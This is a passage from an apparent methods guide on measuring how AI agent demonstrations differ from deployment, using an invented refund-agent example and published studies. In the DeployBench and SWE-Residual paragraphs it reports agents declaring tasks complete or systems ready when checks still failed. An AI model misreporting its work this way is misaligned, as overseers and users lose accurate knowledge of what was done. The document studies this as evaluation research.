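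1. Take equal numbers of examples from the two samples and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the examples set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

If the sources are identical, the number of correct answers on a test set of size n is distributed like the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. For large n, the accuracy is roughly normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n).

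With equal numbers from each side, the best possible classifier also has an accuracy of ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance. A classifier given only each refund request's kind (one of four) could therefore reach at most 65% (½ + 0.30/2). A true accuracy of 80% on the full messages would imply a distance of at least 0.60 between the two sides' messages.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on papers from a machine-learning conference. With 216 test examples, a small neural network detected the difference between papers on Bayesian methods and papers on deep learning in every trial. A fast version of the maximum mean discrepancy test detected it in 26% of trials, and the full version in 91%. When both samples consisted of Bayesian papers, the neural network gave a false alarm in 0.2% of trials.

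The refund demonstration is too small for this test. The owner could combine the 20 runs with 20 logged requests, train a classifier on half of them and test it on the other 20. To keep false alarms below 5%, she would need at least 15 correct answers. Even the best classifier based on the four kinds, which is 65% accurate, would get that many only about a quarter of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, an 80% chance of detection requires about 67 test examples, plus more for training. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) also considers these tests unsuitable for small data sets because they cannot use the full sample for the comparison.

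Using all 400 logged requests would also make accuracy misleading, because a classifier that labelled everything "log" would be right 95% of the time without having learned anything. The usual remedy is to report the AUC, the chance that a random example from one sample gets a higher score than a random example from the other. A value near 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell the samples apart. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the AUC to compare real and synthetic records of system activity.

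A language model can also classify the examples without further training, so every example can be used for testing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) gives a model a coding agent's transcript and the next result from one of the agent's tools. The model then scores how likely the result is to be genuine rather than generated by another language model.

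A classifier is useful mainly because it can show where the samples differ. The owner can read the requests it labelled most confidently and might find, for example, that every demonstrated message contains an order number. She might also find that every demonstrated order number begins with "TEST". That prefix would give the classifier perfect accuracy and a distance of 1, but it may not affect how the agent performs.

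### Maximum mean discrepancy on text embeddings

Software can turn each request into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two sets of embeddings without training a classifier or sorting anything into kinds. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the two samples' averages that any function in a chosen family can produce. For suitable families of smooth functions, the square of this quantity has a simple form:

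MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different requests from the demonstration, and y and y′ are different requests from the log. The kernel k scores the similarity of two embeddings. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The width σ determines how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. A usual setting is the median distance between all pairs, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical.

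Suppose the average similarity is 0.80 between two demonstrated requests, 0.50 between two logged requests, and 0.55 between a demonstrated request and a logged one. MMD² is then 0.80 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.55, or 0.20. The demonstrated requests resemble each other much more than they resemble the log. The owner can check the result with the same permutation test, using MMD² in place of total variation distance. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, but 420 requests have fewer than 90,000 pairs, which a laptop can process in moments.

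The 0.20 has no natural unit, so it needs a reference point. Kaur used MMD and a second distance to compare 9,089 real user queries with two collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench. The distances between benchmarks and real queries ranged from 0.014 to 0.020, and those between the two benchmarks from 0.014 to 0.022, so the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from ordinary use. Kaur adds that the queries represent only ordinary use, and that the benchmarks might be close to the requests of real attackers.

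A small p-value does not show how large the distance between two samples is. *CondRelBench* (2026) compared texts from the medical database PubMed, the forum Reddit and a synthetic source, and all three pairs had the same adjusted p-value, 0.002997. This is the smallest value possible with 1,000 shuffles and a correction for three comparisons. The result is strong evidence that all three sources differ, but it cannot show which two differ most.

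MMD is most useful when the owner has plenty of text and no settled categories. She can also use it to find which requests to add to the demonstration. For each logged request, she subtracts its average similarity to the demonstration from its average similarity to the log. The requests with the highest values are those the demonstration most under-represents. Up to scaling, this difference is what Gretton and colleagues call the witness function.

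However, MMD gives no practical limit on the success rate, because the agent's success doesn't always vary smoothly with the embedding. Adding one clause, such as "my bank is already looking into this", can turn a request the agent handles well into one where it pays twice.

### Matching each dimension is not enough

The same measures apply to input source, state freshness and failures as well as to requests. Two samples can match on each dimension separately and still differ in how the dimensions combine. Suppose that 10% of the demonstration's runs have a stale order record and a different 10% have a payment timeout, so no run has both. In the shop, both problems occur at the same rates but always together, as they might during a holiday sale.

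| Condition | Demonstration | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 90% |
| Stale record only | 10% | 0% |
| Timeout only | 10% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 10% |

The distance is zero for stale records alone and for timeouts alone. Over the four combinations, the distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10), or 0.20. If the agent handles either problem alone but fails when both occur, its success rate falls from 100% to 90%.

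The combined distance is always at least as large as the largest distance on any single dimension. To get the share of stale records, we add up the shares of all combinations that contain one. Differences between the two samples can cancel in that sum, as they do here, but they cannot grow. The separate distances give no useful maximum for the combined distance unless the dimensions are independent in both samples, in which case the combined distance is at most their sum.

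Published studies usually compare task samples one dimension at a time. Lv and colleagues checked that their final tasks matched the original sessions on task type, number of user turns, number of tools available and number of tool calls. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) compared coding benchmarks with 14,603 real coding sessions on six axes, including the technical field and the user's role. Two samples could match closely on every axis and still differ in how often certain combinations occur, such as long conversations that use few tools.

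Measuring every combination soon becomes impossible. Four kinds of request, three input sources, three starting states and three types of fault make 108 combinations, and 20 runs can cover at most 20 of them. The owner could measure only the pairs of conditions she expects to occur together, such as stale records and timeouts. With a larger sample, she could use a classifier on all the recorded conditions at once to find combinations that distinguish the two samples.

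### How the measurement misleads

The distance depends on how finely the owner divides the requests, as the Good–Turing estimate does. If she merged simple and unclear requests into "requests about one item", that group would make up 70% of the demonstration and 60% of the log. The distance would fall from 0.30 to 0.10, although the presenter had still shown no unclear requests. Lv and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared the same 281 tasks with the same 76,155 sessions under two schemes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.029 with their broad task types and 0.146 with the categories they used for comparing benchmarks.

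Very fine categories exaggerate the distance. With 40 equally common kinds of request, 20 runs can include at most half of them, so even a random sample would be at a distance of at least 0.50. The chance level has to be recomputed whenever the categories change.

Embeddings can reflect differences in style rather than in the task. A customer's unpunctuated message and a presenter's polished sentence may be requests for the same refund but have quite different embeddings. Different tasks can also have similar text. *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates business tasks for agents, found text similarity a poor guide to how its tasks differed, because the descriptions shared a template and the important variation was in the tools available to the agent. Two customers could likewise send the shop identical messages about orders in different states.

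To check how much of the distance comes from style, the owner can rewrite the demonstration's requests in the customers' style, keep the content the same and measure again. If most of the distance disappears, that part came from style. The owner can then run the agent on both versions to find out whether style affects its success.

Tiny samples can make different sources look alike. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared constructed false citations with false citations that language models had actually produced, type by type. For six of nine types, it found no significant difference in simple features such as title length. It warns against reading this as equivalence, because each type had only about 5 to 20 examples from language models and the test could easily have missed a difference.

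Showing that two samples are close requires an equivalence test. The owner chooses the largest distance she could tolerate, such as 0.10, assumes that the true distance is larger, and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests for MMD and related measures. A sample of 20 runs would almost never pass at 0.10, because chance alone produces a distance of about 0.15. With 200 independently drawn runs, chance would produce about 0.06.

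## Prepared inputs and inputs as they arrive

A presenter can match the shop's mix of requests exactly and still give the agent easier material than customers send. If an employee crops the photograph of a cracked jug and types in the order number before the run, they have done part of the agent's work. In deployment, the agent or the staff will have to do this work, and sometimes it will not get done.

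### What preparation changes

People prepare inputs in five main ways. They select inputs, for instance by choosing the three sharpest photographs out of thirty. They clean them by correcting spelling or deleting old messages quoted beneath a customer's email. They add facts the customer left out, such as the order number. They convert inputs to another format, for instance by typing out a voice message or turning a photographed receipt into a table. They also remove cases that nobody could solve, such as a demand for a refund on an order that appears in no record.

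Selecting or removing inputs changes which tasks the presenter runs, so it can increase the distance between P and Q. Cleaning, completing or converting inputs usually makes the same kind of task easier, but the total variation distance doesn't reflect this unless prepared inputs have their own category.

With unsolvable requests removed, the sample also cannot show whether the agent recognises them and responds correctly, by asking the customer or passing the case to staff.

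Preparing a demonstration's inputs is misleading only if the inputs in deployment don't have the same preparation. For example, if the shop's web form rejects every request without an order number, a demonstration in which every request has one is representative in that respect.

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023, Google released a "hands-on" video of its model Gemini. It showed a person's hands gesturing and moving objects on a table while a voice commented, as if the model were watching and listening live. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), Google's own account of the prompting behind the video, describes prompting the model with still images and typed text.

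For example, given a single picture of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It named the game rock, paper, scissors when Google's staff showed it all three hand positions together, asked what the person was doing and added the hint that it was a game.

The staff did more preparation for a trick in which someone shuffles three cups and the model has to follow a ball. They numbered the cups' positions and supplied two worked examples, each with pictures, the names of the two cups that changed places and the ball's new position. Gemini then correctly identified a swap it had not seen and updated the ball's position. Chen adds that the model did not always succeed, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes misled it.

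So the staff had picked out the moments that mattered and, in the cup example, shown the model how to track the cups. The published examples support the claim that Gemini could follow the tricks from still pictures when given hints and worked examples. They are not evidence that it could do so in continuous video, which is what viewers appeared to see.

### Measures of preparation

The shop owner can describe preparation with a few percentages, calculated the same way for the demonstration and the log. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the refund example.

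| Measure | Demonstration (20 runs) | Log (400 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Input used exactly as it arrived | 0% | 100% |
| Unusable, as a share of everything that arrived | Unknown | 8% |
| No order number | 0% | 30% |
| No reason for the refund | 0% | 20% |
| Order number and reason both in the customer's first message | 0% (the presenter supplied them) | 55% |
| Contains something other than typed text | 10% | 45% |

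Calculating the share of unusable inputs requires a count of every input that arrived. A presenter who discarded 10 blurred photographs and kept 20 good ones can truthfully report that all 20 were usable, even though a third of the original 30 were discarded.

Rates for single fields don't show how many requests are complete. If 30% of requests lack an order number and 20% lack a reason, the complete share ranges from 50%, if no request lacks both, to 70%, if every request without a reason also lacks a number. The owner has to count complete requests directly. She can also list the share of requests in each format, such as text, photograph or voice message, and compute the total variation distance as she did for kinds of request.

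It also helps to record whether each fact came from the customer unprompted, the customer after a question, the shop's database or an employee. An agent that gets the order number by asking for it has shown an ability that the presenter's messages never test, because they are already complete.

### Rejected images in Thai clinics

A field study of a Google screening system shows why unusable inputs should be counted separately. The system examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It was 90% accurate in the laboratory, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. In the field study, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 clinics in Thailand.

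The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject photographs below a quality threshold. In the clinics, nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit the photographs. Slow internet also delayed uploads, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours.

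A quality threshold protects the accuracy of the results that the system does give, so the loss appears in the number of patients who get one. If r is the share of rejected inputs and a is the accuracy on the rest, the share of all inputs with a correct result is

(1 − r) × a

With a fifth of the images rejected and the laboratory's 90% accuracy on the rest, this would be 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. The figure is only illustrative, because accuracy on the accepted images may also have differed in the clinics.

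Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the researchers responded by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring the patient. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey without changing the system's accuracy.

A later evaluation in Thailand, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found that the system performed similarly to retina specialists. Its positive results were correct 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the specialists, and its negative results were correct 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.4%. The obstacles in the clinics could evidently be overcome, although the researchers still advise anyone introducing such a system to take local conditions and workflows into account.

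### Complete medical cases and people who describe them

The retinal system could detect a bad photograph, but a language model that receives half of a patient's symptoms may have no sign that any are missing. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when members of the public, rather than researchers, give a model the facts.

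Three doctors wrote ten medical cases and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers gave the full text of each case to the language models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They also recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to one of the models or to a control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Participants read a case, acted as the patient, listed possible conditions and chose a course of action. In another experiment, a language model played the patient.

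| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

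Incomplete input explains part of the fall. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. But the models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, or about 69% on average. So roughly 26 percentage points of the fall, which was at least 60 points in total, had occurred by the end of the conversation. At least 34 points came afterwards, when people did not pass on a correct suggestion. The models had offered about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and people were poor at choosing between them.

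If the shop's agent pays refunds itself, only the information that customers leave out would add errors. If it advises employees, they could also make the wrong decision after the agent gives them the correct answer.

### Results with newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that current models are significantly better at answering health questions. However, the older models already named a relevant condition in 95% of complete cases, so improvement on those cases could have recovered little of the loss. In *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi, the Oxford researchers say that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems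 remain.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of writing style from the effect of missing facts. The researchers took 60 written cases from an earlier study of how well ChatGPT Health judges urgency. The cases read like first-person accounts, but they contain details that patients rarely give so precisely, such as exact durations and, in half the cases, vital signs and laboratory values. The researchers had each case rewritten in a patient's style with every fact kept, and gave both versions to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

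The models were right in 81.8% of responses to the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D. With the patient-style text, they were right in 78.7% of responses when they could answer freely and 84.4% when they had to give a single letter. The informal style alone evidently did little harm, and the small drop with free answers probably came largely from how judges converted prose into one of four categories. Together with the Oxford result, this suggests that completing an input helps a model much more than tidying it does, although the two studies used different cases and tasks.

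In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) report a small demonstration of how newer models respond to incomplete messages. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message and reveal the danger later. One opens with vomiting and possible food poisoning, but the patient turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection. The researchers ran each case once on each of three models from July 2026. In nine of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any question. In the vomiting case, no model asked about chronic illness or regular medication in its first reply.

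A general instruction to ask the most important questions first reduced the nine to zero, and the models asked at least three questions about urgency in all 12 cases. But only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply to the vomiting message. The cases are too few to estimate a rate, and Hua and colleagues did not run the same cases with complete opening messages. Still, the results show that part of the problem comes from the instructions to the model, which a developer can change in minutes.

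A system built to ask questions has done well with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which runs on Gemini 2.5, with 100 patients of a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. AMIE questions the patient, tracks what information is missing, and gives the patient a summary to correct before it offers possible diagnoses. Its list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the top three included it in 75%.

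This is closer to the Oxford figure of 69% for conditions mentioned in conversation than to the 34.5% for people's final answers, because the Boston researchers scored AMIE's list rather than what patients concluded from it. The patients typed their own complaints, but they were a carefully selected group. Each had a single complaint that clinic staff had already judged not to be an emergency, had English listed as their primary language and used a device other than a phone. The researchers excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints.

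### Simulated users as substitutes

Testing an agent that asks questions is slow and expensive when people have to answer them, so many developers have a language model play the customer, following written instructions.

In the Oxford experiment, simulated patients did better than people, and their results poorly predicted which cases people would find hard. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never. If their scores had predicted people's scores point for point, the line relating the two would have had a slope of 1. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the course of action and about zero for naming conditions.

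*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares human and simulated customers in customer service, a setting closer to the refund agent's. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles flight bookings and retail orders, including returns. 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. With most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, its success rate was higher than with people.

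Simulated customers were more polite and more forthcoming than real people. Only 1% of the messages from a GPT-4o customer were short, compared with 29% from people, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators often in effect completed the input by giving a name, email address and order number in the opening message, where a person might give only a first name. The 451 people were also following written instructions, so the study does not measure how the agent would do with customers who have lost their order number.

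The choice of simulator also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six success rates with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%, so that the agent's average success rate in simulation was 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of attempts. Its success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English, close to the simulated average, and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, about 11 points below it.

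The errors also went in both directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulator, because an agent can fail a task five times in a row by chance. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance is a less likely explanation for that gap, though there were only three tasks at each success level in simulation.

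Making simulators more realistic has proved difficult. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect the differences they had found, some features moved closer to human behaviour, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

Checks on simulators can also miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately introduced ten faults, such as a simulated user who approves broken work or pursues the wrong goal. Three existing sets of checks detected six, five and six of the ten. Their own set detected all ten, but they had chosen the faults themselves, so it may do less well on others. When they compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions, none was best on all three measures: ranking agents correctly, matching the behaviour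 of users as a group and staying faithful to the individual user.

Simulators remain useful for repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using them for the full set of tasks, then having people complete a smaller set that covers every domain and includes easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. The shop owner could do this to choose between two refund agents, but she needs her customers' own messages to measure the success rate with them.

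### Running the same requests both ways

The most direct way to find out what preparation is worth is to run each task twice:

1. Draw 100 requests at random from everything that arrived, before anyone has set any aside.
2. Save each one exactly as it came, with its attachments.
3. Have someone prepare a second version as the presenter would, and record every change.
4. Have another person check that the two versions still describe the same request.
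5. Run the agent on both versions with the same starting state, the same faults and the same success check.
6. Calculate both success rates over all 100 requests, including any that nobody could prepare.

The fourth step is easy to underestimate. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a doctor checked the 60 patient-style rewrites and found that eight had changed the content or apparent urgency of the case. The researchers replaced those eight.

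A saved message cannot answer the agent's questions. An employee who has read the whole original exchange can play the customer, giving only facts that the agent asks for and the customer knew. Hua and colleagues used a simulated patient under a similar rule in some of their tests, because a fixed script reveals the decisive facts whether or not the model asks for them.

Suppose eight of the 100 requests are unusable because the photograph shows nothing or no record of the order exists. The results for the other 92 follow.

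| | Untouched version succeeds | Untouched version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared version succeeds | 66 | 19 |
| Prepared version fails | 3 | 4 |

After preparation, the agent succeeds on 85 of the 92 usable requests, so a presenter who leaves out the unusable ones would report a success rate of 92%. Across all 100 requests that arrived, the rate is 85% with preparation and 69% without it. Leaving out the unusable requests accounts for about 7 points of the 23-point difference between 92% and 69%, and the other preparation accounts for 16.

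Running both versions of each request gives a more precise comparison than using two separate samples, because differences in difficulty between requests cancel out. Only the 22 requests with different results matter. If preparation had no effect, each would be as likely to favour one version as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 3 would occur less than once in a thousand tests. With b and c for the two counts and n for the number of requests, the standard error of the difference is

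√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is √(22 − 16²/100)/100, or about 4.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval for the effect runs from about 7 to 25 points. Two separate samples of 100 with the same success rates would give a standard error of 5.8 points.

To learn which part of the preparation matters, the owner can undo one change at a time. If restoring the missing order numbers recovers most of the 16 points, a required field on the web form may be cheaper than a better agent. If most of the gain comes from cropping the photographs, she could ask customers to retake them, but some will give up, and she should count them too.

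The eight unusable requests need a separate line in the results, because the agent can fail on them in two very different ways. It might pass six to the staff, which takes some employee time, and pay the other two without evidence. A test on prepared inputs would have contained neither kind of failure.

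## The state the system starts from

The same request can be easier in a demonstration than in deployment if someone has prepared the system that receives it. Suppose a refund agent gets a message about a cracked jug in both settings. In the demonstration, the agent is logged in to the payment service and has an hour-old copy of the order database. In deployment, the login has expired, and the database doesn't yet show that an employee refunded the jug by telephone that morning.

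The starting state has at least eight parts that can differ in this way.

| Part of the state | In the demonstration | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Caches (stored results that save repeating work) | Full after a rehearsal | Empty after a quiet night |
| Logged-in sessions | A few minutes old | Expired overnight |
| Installed software | The versions the developers tested | A mixture of old and new versions |
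| Search indexes | Include every current policy | Lack Monday's change to the returns policy |
| The agent's memory | Empty, or notes from the rehearsal | Months of notes, some of them wrong |
| Leftover files | None | A half-finished refund from yesterday |
| Version of a website | The courier's page as the developers knew it | A new design |
| Load from other users | One request at a time | Dozens at once during a sale |

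A warm state has been prepared in advance, a cold state has not, and a used state contains leftovers from earlier work.

### What a warm cache does to delay

Companies that run language models keep the processed form of a prompt's opening text for a while. If another request begins with the same text, such as an agent's standing instructions, the model doesn't have to process it again. Khailo (2026), in *Keeping the Cache Warm Pays*, measured the effect with prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, or word fragments. After a 30-minute pause, Anthropic's model took 2.9 seconds to begin its reply when the text was no longer stored (a cold cache) and 1.5 seconds when it was (a warm cache). OpenAI's model took 4.4 and 1.3 seconds, and DeepSeek's took 5.4 and 2.0.

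The caches expired at different times. Anthropic's lasted five minutes and was gone after six, and DeepSeek's emptied within about ten minutes. About half of OpenAI's entries survived for 15 to 20 minutes, and none for 30. Google's cache worked on only some requests, however long the pause was.

A presenter who rehearses just before going on stage therefore gets faster replies. Whether customers do too depends on how often the shop receives requests. At 1,000 a month, it receives one every 43 minutes on average. If requests arrive at random, the chance that one comes within five minutes of the last is 1 − e^(−5/43), or about 11%. With a five-minute cache, about nine customers in ten would therefore get their first reply from a cold start. The added delay would be small if the refund agent's instructions are much shorter than Khailo's prompts.

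Other measurements of caching vary widely. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports that caching shortened the wait for a reply to begin by 6% to 31%, depending on the model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which covers a smaller model in local coding sessions, reports a median wait of 69.4 seconds from a cold start and 2.8 seconds from a warm one. The cold and warm starts were on different jobs, so caching may not explain the whole difference.

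Some caches fill up only through use. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) describes an agent that stores its plans and reuses them for similar tasks. After the first fifth of the queries, it had found a usable plan for 14% of them, and by the end for 48%. The first fifth accounted for 32% of the total cost and the last fifth for 11%. A demonstration with a full plan cache would therefore show lower costs than a new customer would see at first.

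### Agents that start from nothing

A cold start can also lower the success rate, because the agent has to do work that someone else would otherwise have done. Benchmarks of environment set-up measure this for coding agents, which need the right programming languages, libraries and databases before they can run any code.

SetupBench contains 93 such tasks, each starting from a fresh Linux system. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the 54 tasks that require preparing a software project. An earlier agent succeeded on 46.3% of them, and the paper's own agent, also called HerAgent, on 70.4%. HerAgent divides the set-up into stages and saves the machine's state after each stage that passes a check.

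In one example from the study, an agent preparing the project DataHub installed the wrong version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, at its seventh step. The installation succeeded, and the error appeared only at the fourteenth step, when part of the project failed to start. If the agent can return to a stage saved before the seventh step, it doesn't have to clean up everything it did afterwards.

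HerAgent ends by repeating the whole set-up on a clean system. This catches set-ups that worked only because of leftovers from earlier attempts, such as a downloaded package or a setting the agent changed by hand and never recorded. A presenter's laptop can contain similar leftovers after weeks of development, so the demonstration may work there and fail on the buyer's machine.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test with software from 51 published research papers. Each agent received a paper, its code and a new cloud machine without graphics drivers, and had 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task. A hidden check then ran a shortened version of one of the paper's experiments. The researchers' own set-up scripts passed all 51 checks. The five models succeeded on 7.8% to 51.0% of tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex did best. These models date from the first half of 2026 or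 earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own, often after testing something easier than the experiment the task required. The agent's report that a system is ready is therefore weak evidence that it is.

### Leftovers from earlier work

After its first day, a deployed agent usually starts in an environment that earlier work has changed. What that work left behind can save the agent effort, but it can also mislead it. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how coding agents handle an earlier agent's unfinished work. They collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete although hidden tests still failed. They then gave another agent the original request and the files or machine as the first agent had left them, with no warning that anything was wrong. They compared its success rate with its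 rate on the same tasks from a clean start.

All five agents, including one running on GPT-6-Sol, did worse than from a clean start. Success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on tasks from Terminal-Bench. The ranking of the agents on DeepSWE also reversed, so a demonstration from a clean start could lead a buyer to choose the wrong agent.

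The inherited work was often nearly right. The median DeepSWE case already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. In 59% to 88% of the failed DeepSWE runs, depending on the agent, the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the agent could pass most of them when it began without the inherited work. The agents evidently used the existing work to judge what remained and didn't check it against the request. A refund agent could make the same mistake by trusting a note that reads "refund sent" when the payment never went through.

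These drops apply only to work that looks finished but isn't, because the researchers selected cases of that kind. If 10% of an agent's tasks began this way and its success rate on them fell by 40 percentage points, its overall success rate would fall by 4 points.

Errors in an agent's memory can be more dangerous than unfinished files. In 150 test cases, *StateWise* (2026) changed one memory record from correct to incorrect and left everything else unchanged. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 42.7%. Deleting the record reduced the harm, but the agent then lacked information it needed for the task.

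Wiping the state before every task isn't always best. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) found that research agents did better when they kept their workspace from one task to the next, especially when they had little time or computing power. Agents that started afresh partly caught up when they had more time or computing power. But agents that kept their workspace sometimes applied a lesson from an earlier task where it didn't hold.

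*LongDS-Bench* (2026) reports that resetting the workspace during a long data analysis helped when the agent had been doing badly and hurt when it had been doing well. Part of this pattern would appear by chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks by their original scores and then compared those same scores with the scores after a reset. A task on which the agent had been unlucky would tend to improve on a second attempt even without a reset.

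### How old the data are

Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, measure how far a system's data lag behind the world. The age at time t is

A(t) = t − u(t)

where u(t) is the time stamp of the newest update that the system has received. Age grows by one day per day and drops when an update arrives. If the shop copies its order records to the agent's database once a week and the copy arrives at once, the age averages 3.5 days and peaks at 7. If every copy takes 12 hours to arrive, the average is 4 days and the peak 7.5.

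Irregular updates raise the average age. Suppose the gaps between updates alternate between 1 day and 13 days. The shop still makes one copy a week on average, but the average age is (1² + 13²)/(2 × 14), or about 6.1 days, because 13 of every 14 days fall within a long gap.

Age doesn't show whether anything has changed since the last update. For that, Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, define freshness as the share of records in a copy that still match the source. Suppose each record changes at random, at an average rate λ. The chance that it hasn't changed by time t after an update is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the interval I between updates gives

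Freshness = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

If each of the shop's records changes every 30 days on average and the agent's copy is updated weekly, λI is 7/30, or about 0.23. On average, 89% of the copy's records are current, and just before an update 79% are.

A refund decision may need several records, such as the order, the payment, the parcel's location, the customer's address and any earlier refund. If five records change independently, the chance that all five are current just before an update is 0.79⁵, or about 31%. The average over the week is 59%, from the same formula with 5λ in place of λ. With the presenter's hour-old copy, all five are current more than 99% of the time. Updating the shop's copy daily instead of weekly would raise its average to 92%.

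The formula assumes that a record is equally likely to change at any time. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that this described web pages well in data from 270 sites over more than four months. The assumption fits orders less well, because they change several times in their first week or two and then hardly at all. Customers tend to ask about recent orders, so the agent will read the records most likely to be out of date. If those records change every two days on average, a copy refreshed weekly has only 28% of them right.

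The owner can avoid the assumption by measuring freshness directly. For each request in her sample, she compares the records the agent would read with the live records at the same moment. Cho and Garcia-Molina note that such a comparison is difficult for a copy of thousands of websites, but the shop controls both databases. She should count separately the differences that would change the refund, since an old telephone number usually wouldn't affect it.

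### Different versions of the same website

A website can change while its data stays the same. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests how well web agents handle such changes, using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions. Most versions imitate the web design of different periods, from early pages with a search box at the bottom to modern ones with icons and pop-up advertisements. The paper sets 231 goals across the three sites, such as finding a fact or buying a product with certain features. The goals and the underlying data are the same in every version, which gives 1,386 tasks.

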